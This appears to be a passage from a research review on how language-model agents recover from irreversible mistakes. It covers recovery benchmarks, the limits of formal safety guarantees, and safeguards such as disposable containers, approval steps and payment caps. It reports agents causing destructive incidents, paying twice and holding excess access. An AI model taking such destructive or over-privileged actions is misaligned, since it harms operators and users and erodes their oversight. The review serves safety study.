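Dokme and colleagues proved from the simulators' code that 15 of these errors had no possible fix, and demonstrated a working fix for 57 others. Even with a known fix and repair guidance, the best model recovered in only 54% of cases in the two test environments where all 12 models ran. Most agents were repairing another model's mistake, which may be harder than repairing their own.

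*UndoBench* (2026) deliberately introduces faults, such as removing the message that confirms an action. An agent that gets no confirmation of a payment may pay twice. Agents completed 83.5% of tasks without faults but recovered in 39.0% of trials with faults. Making repeated requests count only once raised recovery from 43% to 53% on the tasks that agents could complete without faults.

More encouragingly, *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents corrected a substantial share of their errors without help, typically in about two steps. The results probably differ because many mistakes are local and the agent can fix them as it carries on, whereas Dokme and colleagues selected errors that had left something to repair. Such errors often look like successes. For example, an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message that the change worked.

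Better recovery would come too late to fix permanent errors. Dokme and colleagues went through 30 runs step by step to find when repair became impossible. In the nine runs where they could identify the exact step, it was the mistaken action itself. In 14 others, the agent could still have fixed the error at the end of the run. An agent therefore has to test whether it can return before it acts, as SafeMDP does.

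### Guarantees and good enough safeguards

None of the studies in this section proves that a language-model agent will avoid irreversible harm or always have a way back. Their formal results are narrower and include proofs that 15 particular errors have no fix. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 checks, but they derived those answers from the classifier's own rules. The checks therefore show that the software follows its rules, but don't test whether the rules are right.

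Test results also give a much weaker guarantee than a small δ. If a model causes no harm in 27 independent sessions, its risk of harm could still be as high as about 10% per session at the 95% confidence level, and this bound applies only to sessions like those tested.

The theorems in earlier sections do not transfer easily to AI agents that act on real computer systems. SafeMDP needs a map of moves and a smooth safety function, and a command line has neither. A person who confirms each step resembles a mentor, but the mentor theorems need a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations.

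In many uses, though, engineers don't need a theorem, because they can make resets possible. Suppose a coding agent works on a copy of a project inside a disposable container, with no production credentials and no outside connection. A mistake can lose at most one session's work, because someone can delete the container and start again. A person then reviews the changes before they reach the real project, where version control keeps the earlier files. If the isolation is real, the agent can explore freely inside the container without having to recognise irreversible commands.

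Evidence from ordinary coding agents gives this view some support. In nine of ten replications of destructive incidents, Codex CLI and Claude Code caused no harm in 54 sessions, even though both ran without approval prompts. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the replications it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. PocketOS, whose agent had far more access than it needed, recovered its data from a conventional offsite backup.

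The approach works less well when the job itself requires irreversible steps. An agent that answers customers, pays invoices or repairs live servers has to act outside the container. Its operators can limit the damage from one mistake by capping each payment, delaying outgoing messages and requiring approval for large or unusual steps. The agent saves them little work if they have to approve every step, but letting it take some steps without approval carries some risk of permanent harm. So far, they can estimate that risk only from tests and past incidents.
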